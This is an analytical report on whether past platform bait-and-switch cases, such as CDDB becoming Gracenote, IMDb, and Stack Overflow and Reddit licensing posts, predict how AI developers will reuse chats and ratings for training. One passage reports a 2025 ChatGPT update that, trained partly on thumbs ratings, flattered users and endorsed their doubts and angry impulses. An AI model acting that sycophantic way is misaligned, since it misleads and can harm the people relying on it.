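# Do platform bait-and-switch cases predict how AI developers will reuse user content and feedback for training?

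## Bait-and-switch, user data and what a prediction would say

Many online services depend on content that users supply without pay, and some companies have changed the rules for that content after collecting a lot of it. AI chatbot developers also collect users' conversations and ratings and train their models on them. Whether the older cases predict what these developers will do next depends on how similar the two situations are.

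In the 1990s, a computer could count and time the tracks on a music CD but could not name them, because the disc held almost nothing but sound. Two programmers, Ti Kan and Steve Scherf, built a shared database called CDDB to supply the names. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, a listener's software looked up each disc by its track lengths. If nobody had entered the disc before, a window opened for the listener to type in the album's details, which other users could then find. The founders later turned the database into a company, Gracenote, which closed its software licence and blocked programs whose makers would not accept it.

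When a ChatGPT user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down under an answer, OpenAI may train its models on the entire conversation, even if the user has told it not to train on their chats, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The CD listener knew that the entry would go into a shared collection, but the chatbot user may only want to complain about a bad answer. Both are contributors, which here means people who give a service content, corrections or ratings without pay, whether or not they mean to build something shared.

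### What counts as a bait-and-switch

In this report, a bait-and-switch means attracting unpaid contributions under one set of terms or assurances, then changing those terms to the contributors' disadvantage once the material has accumulated.

The contribution must be unpaid. A chatbot subscriber's chats also meet this condition, because the monthly fee pays for the service and the company pays nothing for them.

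The contributor must also have had an assurance, or at least a reasonable expectation, about what would happen to the material. In *CDDB_HOWTO*, CDDB, Inc. (1998) told software makers that its servers were "designed to be open" and that users of freeware and shareware could consult them for free. It also said that commercial uses had to be negotiated and that nobody could download the archive. Yet peterb (2005), an early user, recalled in the blog post *Baroque Works* a time when anyone could install the whole database on a hard drive. The assurance had limits, and they seem to have tightened before the closure, so it is harder to say what a listener typing in track names was entitled to expect.

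The next element of a bait-and-switch is an adverse change made after the material has accumulated. Most revisions of terms are not adverse. In *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, lists seven revisions between December 2024 and July 2026. One added a link to a health-data policy and merged some regional notices, and another did little more than move an effective date. Only the September 2025 revision widened the use of consumers' chats for training. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded it as a move from opt-in, where the company uses data only if the user agrees, to opt-out, where it uses the data unless the user refuses. Counting every revision would therefore greatly overstate the number of changes that matter.

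The last condition is that the contributor cannot in practice take the material back. A company that let people withdraw everything would only be proposing a new deal, which they could decline. Chatbot developers allow partial withdrawal. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* states that a user who switches training off keeps both new and stored chats out of future training runs. The data stays in models Anthropic has already trained and in runs it has already started.

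"Bait-and-switch" has an older meaning in consumer law. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Guides Against Bait Advertising* (1967), which US regulators wrote for advertisers, define bait advertising as "an alluring but insincere offer" to sell something that the advertiser does not want to sell. The advertiser aims to switch the buyer to another product, usually a more expensive one. The central element is that the offer is insincere when it is made. Under the rule on initial offers in *16 CFR Part 238*, an advertiser who secures the first contact by deception breaks the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying.

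A platform can pull a bait-and-switch even if its founders were sincere. EFF recounts that Scherf later defended the closure of CDDB by arguing that only a commercial owner and a business model could keep the service going, and a founder can hold that view after years of honestly believing in a free service. Similarly, an AI developer may mean every word of its present privacy promises, but its sincerity is weak evidence of what the company will do under different owners or with less money.

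A simple price rise also falls outside the definition, because a customer who objects can leave without losing anything. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), a subscription price increase comes with at least 30 days' notice and takes effect at the next renewal, so the customer can cancel first. But someone who leaves over a change in data use may have had years of conversations used to train models that the company continues to sell.

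Training that a company disclosed from the start does not count as a bait-and-switch either, even if users dislike the default. For example, a person who opens a ChatGPT account today accepts terms that let OpenAI use content to develop and improve its services and that offer an opt-out from training.

Disclosure is a matter of degree, however. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The comparison covered 28 documents, six of them from OpenAI, and in nearly every case secondary pages described practices that the main policy left out. If a company mentions training only on a help page that few people open, users may reasonably assume it doesn't happen, and a later, plainer statement of the same practice will look to them like a change. These cases are the hardest to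 classify, and people who already believe in the bait-and-switch pattern will tend to count them as examples.

### What each kind of term does

"Terms" here means the terms of service, the privacy policy and the linked notices, which serve different purposes but together set out what a company may do with what users give it.

Terms of service are a contract between the company and the user, who accepts it by using the service. They include a content licence, which is the user's permission for the company to use material that the user owns. Under OpenAI's terms, users keep their rights in what they type and own the output, but OpenAI reserves the right to use both. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the same division. Owning a conversation therefore does not by itself prevent a company with a broad licence from training on it.

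The rules for ratings are even looser. OpenAI may use feedback "without restriction or compensation to you", and Anthropic may use it however it chooses. Anthropic counts thumbs ratings as feedback and stores the related conversation as part of that feedback.

Companies use privacy policies to describe what personal data they collect, why they collect it and who they pass it to. OpenAI states that its privacy policy is not part of the contract. The policy still has legal weight in the United States because the Federal Trade Commission can require companies to give notice of their data practices and to follow them, as King and colleagues explain. But King and colleagues also say this does little for ordinary readers, who have to find the policy, understand it and then decide whether to use the service at all.

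OpenAI and Anthropic can also change their own terms. OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice, by email or inside the product, of changes that materially harm the user, and all other changes take effect when it posts them. Anthropic may revise its terms at its discretion, and a user who keeps using the service after the notice has agreed to the changes. With either company, a user who disagrees must stop using the service. On paper, then, an assurance elsewhere in the contract lasts only as long as the company leaves it there, though courts and regulators may not fully accept that arrangement.

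Individuals use consumer plans, free or paid, under standard terms, while organisations use business plans under commercial terms. OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' inputs and outputs by default, but both make an exception when a business customer chooses to send feedback.

### How a conversation becomes training data

The question concerns two kinds of material. Interaction data consists of the prompts, outputs, uploaded files and surrounding context that pass between a user and an AI product. Explicit feedback is a rating, correction or comment that the user deliberately submits about an output.

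Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists four ways a consumer's chats can reach training. The user can allow it in the settings, click a feedback button or join something like a tester programme, or the company's systems can flag the conversation for a safety review. Anthropic separates the chats from the user's account identity before using them. OpenAI also takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training sets.

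How a user's conversation is used depends on the stage of training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns a general text model into an update of ChatGPT. First, trainers pair a prompt with an ideal answer, written by a person or an existing model, and adjust the new model to make such answers more likely. A user's conversation can supply the prompt and sometimes the answer.

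After that, the model writes its own answers, the developer scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Users' ratings can contribute to that score. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together caused this, and that the ratings had likely amplified it because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

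Users can give feedback without clicking anything. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, used a language model to sort users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. They found that 26.5% of the messages retried a request and included some feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint, while 1.25% were open praise. They then had a model rewrite each unsatisfactory answer using the user's next message. This produced preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Training on such a pair raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

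Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, dispensed with the rewriting. In their example a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, the model replies with a full sentence, and the user complains that the instruction was yes or no only. The method takes the model's original reply and computes a score for each token (a word or piece of a word):

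score = log [ P(token, given the conversation and the complaint) / P(token, given the conversation alone) ]

Here P is the probability that the model itself assigns to the token, given the tokens before it. Tokens that become less probable once the model has seen the complaint get a negative score, and training makes them less likely. The user's complaint therefore acts as the correction. These research methods show that an ordinary conversation can serve as training material without a rating, but they do not show what any company does with its own logs.

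The remaining way user conversations can be used for training is through safety classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for harmful content and learn from examples of what to flag and what to let through. Anthropic reserves the right to use flagged conversations to train these classifiers even when the user has opted out of training. Opting out therefore stops the main use of conversations for training, but they can still be used through feedback and safety review.

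However a conversation enters the training set, training turns it into small adjustments to the model's numerical parameters, mixed with the effects of the rest of the data. The company can delete its stored copy of the chat, but this doesn't remove the chat's effects from the finished model, which has no matching entry to delete.

### Five predictions

The platform cases suggest five claims about what AI developers will do. Each claim must be specific enough that it could turn out false, because a vague enough story about greedy companies fits almost any behaviour. The claims are also separate, so a developer could confirm one and refute another.

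1. Direction: terms grow more permissive after the user base has grown. The prediction fails if developers leave their terms alone as they grow, or tighten them. A snapshot cannot settle it. King and colleagues found in 2025 that all six developers appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, but for five of the six they looked only at the policies of a single month, and a company whose terms were permissive on its first day has not moved.

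2. Plan: the change falls on those with the least bargaining power, which here means individuals on consumer plans. It fails if developers also withdraw the default exclusion from business customers, or start with them. Paying is not the dividing line. In Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company applied its new training terms to free and paying individuals alike and left its commercial customers out.

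3. Retroactivity: the change covers material already given. A retroactive change permits new uses of data that the company collected under the earlier terms. If developers confine new uses to what people submit afterwards, the prediction fails. Some cases will fall in between: Anthropic limited its 2025 change to "new or resumed" chats, and a resumed chat can contain messages from before the change.

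4. Enclosure: contributors lose free access to what they gave. Enclosure means turning openly shared contributions into an asset whose owner restricts or charges for access, as Gracenote did with the track listings. For a chatbot, the fair test is whether users can still read, copy and reuse their own conversations without paying. Counting every fee for a better model as enclosure would make the prediction impossible to refute, since a company may charge for its best model from the outset.

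5. Persistence: the change survives protest. It fails if a developer withdraws the change, or narrows it substantially, after users object. Where nobody objects, the case is no evidence either way.

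## The view that AI developers will follow the platforms

People who expect AI developers to loosen their terms can point to what happened to the volunteer projects of the early internet. They argue that a collection of unpaid contributions grows more valuable every year, until whoever controls the servers can earn more by restricting access to it than by leaving it open.

In EFF's account, volunteers built free resources, struggled to keep them online as they grew, and sold them to commercial buyers. The large technology companies then got where they are by "harvesting this public commons, and then locking it away". The account compares this to the enclosure of common land, when landowners fenced off fields that villagers had shared. EFF attributes the gloomiest version of this history to a pessimist and does not think the outcome is inevitable. It cites Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap, a world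 map that volunteers maintain, as counterexamples.

The writer Cory Doctorow calls a related decline "enshittification". A platform first treats its users well to attract them, then exploits them to benefit its business customers, and finally exploits those customers too. This adds to the enclosure story the claim that exploitation comes later, because a company gains little by exploiting people before they depend on it.

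When the CD database CDDB imposed a new licence in 1999, readers of the technology news site Slashdot argued about it under the story *Escient (CDDB company) trying to monopolize market?*. One who had entered dozens of albums asked, "Will they pay me?" Another called the company's behaviour a "bait-and-switch" tactic and predicted that it would fail because programmers would build something else.

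### How CDDB became Gracenote

In November 1997 CDDB held 125,241 entries, according to the README (a plain-text guide) for the database archive of xmcd (1997), Ti Kan's CD player program. Anyone could download the whole collection. The README discouraged this only for people with slow connections, because the file was large. It also invited users to submit their own entries.

Escient, a home electronics company, bought CDDB in August 1998. It promised that little would change for the developers whose programs used the database, as Chalmers (1999) reported. By December the whole archive was no longer available for download. The *CDDB_HOWTO* of that month also required software makers to credit CDDB, Inc. in their programs and to submit each program for testing before release. Its sample entry carried the line "Copyright (c) 1998 CDDB Inc.", so a player that followed the sample would have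 submitted what its user typed under the company's copyright notice. That notice may not have given the company any rights in a list of song titles.

The licence letters reached developers on Monday 8 March 1999. Each player had to show the CDDB logo for at least two seconds during a lookup, link to the CDDB website and include a mail icon for sending in new entries. Programmers disliked all these requirements, but two other clauses in the extracts on Slashdot had larger effects. Developers had to use CDDB as their only online source of CD information. Their players could also send listings only to Escient, so a listener who typed in an album could no longer use the same player to give the entry to a rival collection.

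Listeners were reading something quite different. xmcd's *CD Database Servers* (1999), notes dated three days after the letters, still assured users of Kan's program that access was free of charge and encouraged them to submit missing albums to the master database "for others to share". Both statements were narrowly accurate, since listeners paid nothing and other people did see their entries. The new restrictions applied to software makers, and a listener who only typed in track names had no reason to see the licence.

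Escient's database business later took the name Gracenote, and in March 2001 it began refusing programs without a licence. Slashdot's *CDDB No Longer Allows Grip Users to Connect* opens with a report from a user of Grip, a free program for copying CDs, who tried to look up a new disc and got an error message about a missing or expired licence. Users of other players reported the same thing. An editor soon added that the connection worked again without payment, so this first block was short or uneven. Some commenters pointed out that Gracenote offered a free licence for non-commercial software.

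However, the company defined "commercial" broadly. Janik (2002), on a GNOME desktop developers' mailing list, quoted a Sun Microsystems employee's reading of the licensing page. By that reading, a program was commercial if its maker earned support fees, or even if the website that linked to the download carried advertising, so companies such as Red Hat, which distributed free software and sold services around it, would have needed a licence. Janik answered that Debian, a free operating system, had already switched its version of xmcd to prefer freedb, a free rival.

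Gracenote also cut off Roxio's popular CD-recording software, and the two companies went to court. Stereophile's *Free Music Service Disappearing?* reported that nearly one million people had entered data and that Gracenote had just obtained two patents on looking up information about recordings. These could make the service harder to imitate. The companies settled the case in 2001 for an undisclosed sum, according to MusicBrainz's *Gracenote*. By 2003 Gracenote also had a licence for listeners that limited them to personal, non-commercial use and barred them from passing its data to any third party, although six years earlier users of the same program could download the entire database.

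### Whether the data or only the software was open

Accounts differ on what Escient closed. MusicBrainz's *About* describes the original database as licensed under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone copy and change a work if they pass it on under the same terms. If that is correct, Escient restricted data that contributors had a written right to share.

The early documents support a weaker claim. In the 1997 README, xmcd's makers claimed copyright in the database specifications and disclaimed responsibility for the content, but they stated no licence for the entries. Some Slashdot commenters in 1999 remembered the GPL, but they connected it with the software, and one still had a GPL-licensed copy of the server program.

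*The Internet CD Database Server Archive README* (Kaiser, 1999), which accompanied freedb's data, does include a GPL notice that covers the listings. Kaiser had to explain how a software licence could apply to track names, and proposed treating the text files as source code. He also acknowledged that part of the data came from the old xmcd archive. An earlier notice may have existed elsewhere in that archive, because a README need not repeat every licence. But on this evidence, the earlier software was under the GPL, while the earlier data was free to download without any stated licence.

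CDDB's contributors therefore had a reasonable expectation, based on years of open practice and Escient's 1998 promise, but probably no written guarantee. Jamie McCarthy, a commenter in the 2001 Slashdot discussion, thought they should have noticed. McCarthy quoted terms on Gracenote's site that reserved all rights, and argued that a truly free project makes that obvious within sixty seconds of a first visit. This is good advice for anyone choosing where to contribute, but the 2001 terms don't show what contributors saw in 1996.

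### Scherf's defence and the free successors

Scherf defended the closure in an interview with *Wired* in 2006. He accepted that others had the right to copy the database as it was before the lock-up and continue it themselves, as freedb had done, but he doubted that they would last. EFF quotes him as saying that the dedication CDDB needed "could not be found in a community effort", and he cited freedb's stagnation as proof. He expected Gracenote's service to run for decades.

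Rebuilding was hard. A day after the licence letters arrived, programmers had started a replacement called the CD Index, and they expected to have to retype everything. When Chalmers wrote, it had 1,000 albums, while CDDB had around a quarter of a million CDs. freedb could start from the old archive, but that copy dated from 1997, when the database was about half as large. The company kept the entries volunteers had added since then.

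Scherf was partly right about what followed. freedb closed in 2020. Gnudb, which derives from it, is still open to everyone, but it has far fewer contributors and covers less of the latest music. Gracenote became a multi-million dollar company and was owned by Sony and later Nielsen.

MusicBrainz is the main evidence against him. Robert Kaye founded it in July 2000 in response to the closure of CDDB, and a non-profit foundation still runs it 26 years later. Anyone may download most of its data and use it for any purpose. The foundation asks for donations and raises money from companies by offering them licences and a live data feed, without closing the collection.

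The cost of servers does not fully explain Escient's licence either. A company that needed money could have charged hardware makers for lookups, but the exclusivity clause and the ban on sending listings elsewhere kept new entries away from competitors. Scherf could have replied that the two goals are connected, because a manufacturer will not pay for a database it can download for free. MusicBrainz addresses this real difficulty by offering businesses convenience and up-to-date copies.

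### The Internet Movie Database

The change was slower at the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). It began in the 1980s on Usenet, a network of discussion groups, where film fans compiled lists of actors, directors and trivia. The lists became a shared database, which later went on the web through a server at Cardiff University. *Internet Movie Database Frequently Asked Questions* (1996) gave the IMDb team's objective as making movie information "*freely* available on-line". The database then covered more than 65,000 films. Users had supplied all of its data and could install a copy of it on their own computers.

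The project became a company around this time. Col Needham, who coordinated it, told VentureBeat that by 1995 it had grown so large that incorporating was the best way forward. This is close to Scherf's reasoning. Amazon first approached the company in December 1997, and Needham says the sale closed on 24 April 1998. EFF puts the price at around $55 million. A few of the volunteers became employees or shareholders, and the rest received nothing.

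IMDb meets some of the conditions for a bait-and-switch better than others. Contributors were unpaid and could not in practice take the material elsewhere. CDDB's users could at least restart from the 1997 archive, but IMDb's copying policy prevented a similar restart. IMDb's *The Internet Movie Database Distributors list* (2007) still included the policy, which carries a 1996 copyright notice. The policy let people pass the files on without a fee, but they needed the company's permission to use them to build another online database.

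The same policy weakens the claim that contributors had an assurance, because someone who sent in a cast list in 1997 could have read that the company reserved its rights. People who had posted to the Usenet lists years earlier have a stronger complaint, because they gave their work before the company existed.

The change for the worse came late and gradually. Amazon built IMDbPro, a paid service for film professionals, on the data, but the public could still read the website for free. The clearest loss came in July 2017, when IMDb replaced its downloadable lists with a smaller set. Alberani (2017), who maintained a free program for reading the lists, found that 49 files totalling 1.9 gigabytes had become six files totalling 361 megabytes. The new files covered nearly all the films and about 1.8 million more people, but they left out the trivia, quotes, plot summaries, biographies and soundtracks.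 Downloading them also required an Amazon account and a small payment for data transfer. IMDb now offers fuller bulk data under contract through AWS Marketplace, as *IMDb Essential Metadata for Movies/TV/OTT (Bulk data)*.

So IMDb is a clear case of enclosure but only partly a bait-and-switch, because nineteen years passed between the sale and the 2017 cut, and by then the company's own staff had also added to the data. If AI developers followed this example, users might not notice a change for a long time.

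### When a change of terms pays

Two cases cannot establish a rule, but the enclosure view also offers a reason why the pattern should recur. A company compares what it would gain from new terms with what they would cost. The change pays when

G > L + C

where G is the extra gain from the accumulated stock of contributions, L is the value of the future contributions that the company loses because people leave, and C is the legal and reputational cost.

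In an invented example, L is 3 and C is 1, in any unit of money. In year one the service has collected very little, and new terms would bring in a gain of 1. Changing the terms would leave the company worse off by 3, so it keeps its promises. By year five the stock has grown and the gain is 9, so the same change would leave the company better off by 5. If the gain rises by 2 a year, it passes the threshold of 4 in year three, even though nobody in the company has become less honest.

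The inequality also explains why a sale can matter so much. A new owner may have a larger G than the founders did, perhaps because it has other products that could use the data, as Amazon did. It may also care less about the founders' reputation among volunteers.

The example does hold one thing fixed that would normally move. A service with more users also has more future contributions to lose. L can be broken down as

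L = (share of contributors who leave) × (value of everyone's future contributions)

Suppose that in year one everyone's future contributions are worth 6 and half the contributors would leave, so the loss, L, is 3. If those contributions are worth 30 by year five and half would still leave, L is 15, and a gain of 9 no longer justifies the change. L stays at 3 only if the share who would leave has dropped to one in ten. The argument therefore works only if lock-in rises as the service grows. Lock-in is whatever makes leaving hard, including the history, contacts and habits that a user cannot take along.

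Escient's licence kept L low by contract. CDDB needed new entries because record companies kept releasing new discs. Under the exclusivity clause, people using a licensed player kept submitting entries to CDDB, whatever they thought of the company, unless they changed their software. IMDb kept L low by leaving its website free, so ordinary visitors who corrected cast lists had little reason to stop.

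G also has to be the gain from the change itself, which is smaller than the total value of the data. A company gains nothing by permitting a use that its terms already allow.

Most of the five predictions follow from the inequality. Terms loosen over time because G grows with the stock. The change falls on individuals because organisations can negotiate, sue or withdraw large contracts, which makes L and C higher for business plans. The change covers old material because the accumulated gain comes from it. It stays in place despite protest if the people who complain keep using the service, since complaints alone don't affect L.

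It is less clear that AI developers will enclose user content. Gracenote had to restrict access to the listings because they were its product. An AI developer sells access to a model, and it can train that model on a user's conversations while still letting the user read and copy them.

### From the platforms to AI developers

Applied to chatbots, the argument needs six premises, and most of them can be disputed.

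1. AI developers hold a growing stock of material that users supplied without pay. This is hard to deny for any popular chatbot that keeps its users' history, although deletion by users and limits on storage make the stock smaller than the total number of conversations would suggest.

2. Looser terms would make the stock worth considerably more to the developer. This is disputable. A track listing from 1997 is still correct today, but a conversation with an old model may be of little use for training a much better one. A developer that already trains on its users' chats by default also has less left to gain.

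3. The developer can change the terms on its own, and the change can cover material it already has. The first half is mostly secure as a matter of contract, since OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to revise their terms. The second half is disputable, because courts and regulators may not let new terms apply to old data.

4. Few users would leave or stop contributing. This is disputable too. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's new terms can open an account with a competitor in minutes, whereas in 2001 a listener had to find a player that used freedb and accept a smaller database. On the other hand, years of saved conversations are hard to move, and many people never read the notice.

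5. The legal and reputational costs stay below the gain. Here the platform cases may mislead. CDDB's contributors gave away the titles of songs, which were printed on the CD case anyway. Chatbot users type in medical worries and private letters, so a developer that misuses them risks much more anger and much larger penalties.

6. Developers take the profitable course when they see it. The inequality shows when a change would pay, but somebody still has to decide to make it. Kaye put MusicBrainz under a non-profit foundation, and the managers of a company may also keep a costly promise because they believe in it or want to hire people who do. Those who hold the enclosure view reply that such managers tend to lose the argument once money is short or the owner changes.

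If all six premises hold, the developer will loosen its terms sooner or later. The history of the platforms is mainly relevant to the last three, since some owners saw the gain, judged that they could survive users' anger, and were right. Forums such as Reddit and Stack Overflow, which licensed their users' posts to AI developers, are a closer comparison than CD listings. How well famous cases support a forecast also depends on how many similar companies never made such a change.

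The claim that developers will break their promises "sooner or later" is weak because a developer that has kept its promises for three years fits it as well as one that has broken them. Testing the view requires specifying which events should lead a developer to break its promises. The obvious candidates are a change of owner, a shortage of cash, and a new training method that makes old conversations more valuable.

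## Forums that licensed their users' posts to AI developers

Stack Overflow and Reddit sold AI developers access to posts that volunteers had written for one another. The sales involved no new terms, but both companies separately changed their terms to tighten the rules on copying posts in bulk.

### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a site where programmers answer each other's technical questions. It belongs to Stack Exchange, a network of similar sites run by the same company. Contributors publish their posts under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-SA, which lets anyone copy and adapt a post, even for profit, if they credit the author and release any adaptation under the same licence. The author cannot revoke this permission. The company's own terms also make every contribution "perpetually and irrevocably licensed to Stack Overflow", according to ABC News' *AI is learning from what you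 said on Reddit*.

For years the company also published a "data dump", a free download of the network's public posts. This gave contributors some practical protection, because if the company treated them badly, someone could use the archive to open a rival site, as freedb did with CDDB's old listings.

Chatbots then threatened the business. Programmers who used to reach Stack Overflow through Google could now ask a chatbot instead, and some chatbots had already trained on everything posted there. The company responded with deals that let Google and OpenAI use its archive to improve their models, and it kept the revenue. In OpenAI's May 2024 announcement of its deal, Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, put the archive at more than 59 million questions and answers. Bilic Arar, in *Do not delete*, quotes the companies as saying that OpenAI would use "enhanced content and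 feedback from the Stack Overflow community" and credit the community within ChatGPT.

Although anyone may copy the posts for free, a paid connection supplies new ones promptly and in a convenient format, and it may also reduce the risk of a dispute over the Creative Commons conditions. The agreement promised credit to "the Stack Overflow community", whereas CC BY-SA requires credit to the individual author. That difference matters legally only if training needs the author's permission, and AI developers dispute that it does.

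When some users protested by deleting or rewriting their answers, Stack Overflow restored the posts and suspended accounts. One user reported a seven-day ban after changing top-rated answers, according to The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024). Vumetric's *Stack Overflow suspends user for editing posts in OpenAI protest* (2024) quotes an email in which moderators told a suspended user that posts "become part of the collective efforts of others". The moderators had a point, since deleting a good answer mainly hurts the next programmer with the same problem. But if the posts are a collective work, that is also a reason to keep the whole archive easy to download.

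Chandrasekar put the protesters in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users. That comparison understates the protest, because most visitors to such a site only read. The protesters' share of the people who write answers would be a more useful figure.

In June 2023, almost a year before the OpenAI agreement, a scheduled bulk data dump did not appear. *The data dump diversion* (jlericson, 2023), written by a former employee, collects the executives' explanations. The chief technology officer, Jody Bailey, wrote that senior leadership had stopped the dump while it worked out how to protect the data from misuse by companies building language models. A colleague added that the company had only meant to pause it. Releases resumed, and the last one on the Internet Archive, a public digital library, came out in April 2024.

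In July 2024 the company moved the downloads to its own site. heise's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI* reported that anyone downloading the file then had to confirm that it was for their own use and for projects that did not include training a large language model. If they passed it on for such training, Stack Overflow could refuse them future downloads. Users objected that CC BY-SA explicitly forbids additional restrictions.

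Stack Exchange's condition on data-dump downloads was weaker than it looked, because it left the licence on the posts unchanged and named only one penalty, the loss of later downloads. People also had to download each site in the network separately. In *Timeline for Announcing a change to the data-dump process*, a commenter called the process annoying but compared it to "potholes and speedbumps", not a brick wall. Stack Exchange later added four more restrictions on automated access, which it said should not affect day-to-day use.

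*Save the data dump* accused the company of protecting its revenue, since it still sold the data to AI companies and only wanted to stop them from getting it for free. The company could answer that those same AI companies were taking away its visitors. Both explanations fit the new condition, and both could be true. Either way, contributors who had nothing to do with AI found it harder to get a full copy of their own community's work.

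### Reddit

Reddit hosts more than 100,000 active discussion forums, called subreddits, run by volunteer moderators. Users keep the copyright in their posts and give Reddit a non-exclusive licence. Since at least 2018, the user agreement has allowed Reddit to share posts with partner companies.

AI developers were using the posts long before they paid for them. In a February 2024 draft of its share-offering documents, Reddit called its data "a foundational piece" of current AI technology and of many language models. A user who objects to AI training therefore had grounds for complaint before any deal existed, and the deals mainly changed who earned money from the training.

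In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge heavy users of the interface that other programs use to fetch its posts. According to Search Engine Land, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told the *New York Times* that "the Reddit corpus of data is really valuable" and that the company did not need to give all of that value to the largest companies for free. Several popular independent phone apps also used the interface and closed because they could not afford the charges. In June 2023 moderators shut thousands of subreddits in protest. Reddit exempted some accessibility and moderation tools but kept the charges.

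Reddit began signing licences in January 2024. Fortune (2024), citing the share-offering documents, reported that the contracts were worth $203 million in total over two to three years and that Reddit expected at least $66.4 million of that in 2024. According to 404 Media, Reuters put the Google licence at $60 million a year. Under the partnership statement quoted by 9to5Mac, Google received a structured feed of new posts and access to the existing archive, and could use both to display Reddit content and to train models. Reddit reached an agreement with OpenAI in May.

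Reddit (2024) told investors that it had received a letter from the Federal Trade Commission on 14 March about a non-public inquiry into its sale, licensing or sharing of users' content for AI training.

Reddit's users received none of the licence money, but they can withdraw their posts more easily than Stack Overflow's contributors. A user can delete a post, and Reddit says its contracts require partners to delete it too, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit’s DMCA case against SerpApi and Perplexity survives dismissal* (2026). Deletion can keep a post out of later training runs, but it does not remove the post from models that have already been trained. ABC News reported that Reddit had not tried to punish protesters, and could not easily have done so because its moderators hold so much power.

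A platform that upsets its users by licensing their posts also puts its advertising revenue at risk. In the second quarter of 2025, Reddit's "other revenue", which includes data licensing, was $35 million, or about 7% of the total, according to Sherwood News' *Reddit bounces on report that it’s in talks with Google, OpenAI*. The rest, roughly $465 million, came from advertising, which depends on people visiting the site. If the deals had driven away enough users to cut advertising by one thirteenth, Reddit would have lost as much as it gained, a risk it evidently judged to be small.

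Investors now expect such income, so managers who wanted to stop selling users' posts would have to explain that to shareholders. Reddit (2026) reported that its long-term contracts, mostly for content licensing, would bring in $118.9 million in 2026 but only $24.8 million in 2027, so it needs new deals to replace them. *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the company's shares fell 21% in a day, their steepest drop since it went public, after it announced strong sales but no new licences at the end of July 2026.

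*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites a July 2026 report that Reddit was reconsidering the benefits of its deal with Google because Google's AI summaries were reducing traffic to websites. *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) reports that Reddit said in October it would test a version of the site that only logged-in users could read, partly to keep AI companies from copying its content. If Reddit adopts that version, people will have to log in to read posts that volunteers wrote for the public, and the case for calling this enclosure will be much stronger.

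### Reddit's lawsuits

Reddit has also sued companies that it accuses of taking posts without a licence. In 2025 it sued Anthropic in a California state court, alleging that Anthropic's bots had copied posts to train Claude. Anthropic moved the case to a federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to state court, finding that Reddit's claims rested on other things, such as the access rules in its user agreement and its privacy commitments to users (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). She did not decide whether Anthropic did what Reddit alleges.

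In a separate suit, Reddit (2025) accused three data-collection companies of copying its posts from Google's search results, alleging that they had opened almost three billion results pages in two weeks of July 2025. The suit also names Perplexity, an AI search company, as a customer of one of them, SerpApi. On 31 July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer refused to dismiss most of Reddit's claims under a US law against breaking digital locks, according to MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026). But he dismissed the unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims because he considered them copyright claims in substance, although Judge Thompson had let both kinds of claim proceed against Anthropic. Neither suit had produced a decision on the merits by late 2026.

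Critics doubt that Reddit is the right party to bring the lawsuit. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, points out that users own the copyright in their posts and that SerpApi was copying from Google. Judge Engelmayer held that the law does not allow only copyright owners to sue, as Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains. He also gave weight to Reddit's deletion feature, which unlicensed copying bypasses, because people are more candid about subjects such as addiction and mental health when they can remove a post later. Reddit's control over copying therefore gives users some protection, though any damages would go to Reddit.

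Automattic, which owns Tumblr and WordPress.com, may be a third case. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) lists press reports from 2024 that both services would sell users' data to train AI tools, with OpenAI as a buyer. Those reports do not establish what users had agreed to or what Automattic delivered, so this case is much weaker evidence than the other two.

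### New terms and new uses of old terms

Stack Overflow and Reddit both sold access to their contributors' posts without needing them to accept new terms. Stack Overflow already held a perpetual licence to the posts, and the Creative Commons licence also gave everyone else broad rights to them. Reddit already had permission to share posts with partners. The terms that changed were Reddit's charges for its data interface and Stack Overflow's download condition, both of which applied to people who copy posts in bulk.

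On a strict reading, the sales were not a bait-and-switch, because the companies used an existing licence for a new purpose. Their defenders can add that a broad licence is meant to cover unforeseen uses. This defence is strongest for Stack Overflow, because Creative Commons is well known for allowing strangers to reuse work, even commercially, and a programmer who disliked that could have published elsewhere.

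Contributors can reply that they relied on how the sites worked as well as on the legal text. Someone who answered a question in 2012 expected other programmers to read it, and probably assumed the broad wording was a legal precaution. This argument is stronger against Reddit, whose licence was one clause in a long user agreement. It is still weaker than a complaint about a broken promise, because Reddit seems never to have promised not to sell the posts.

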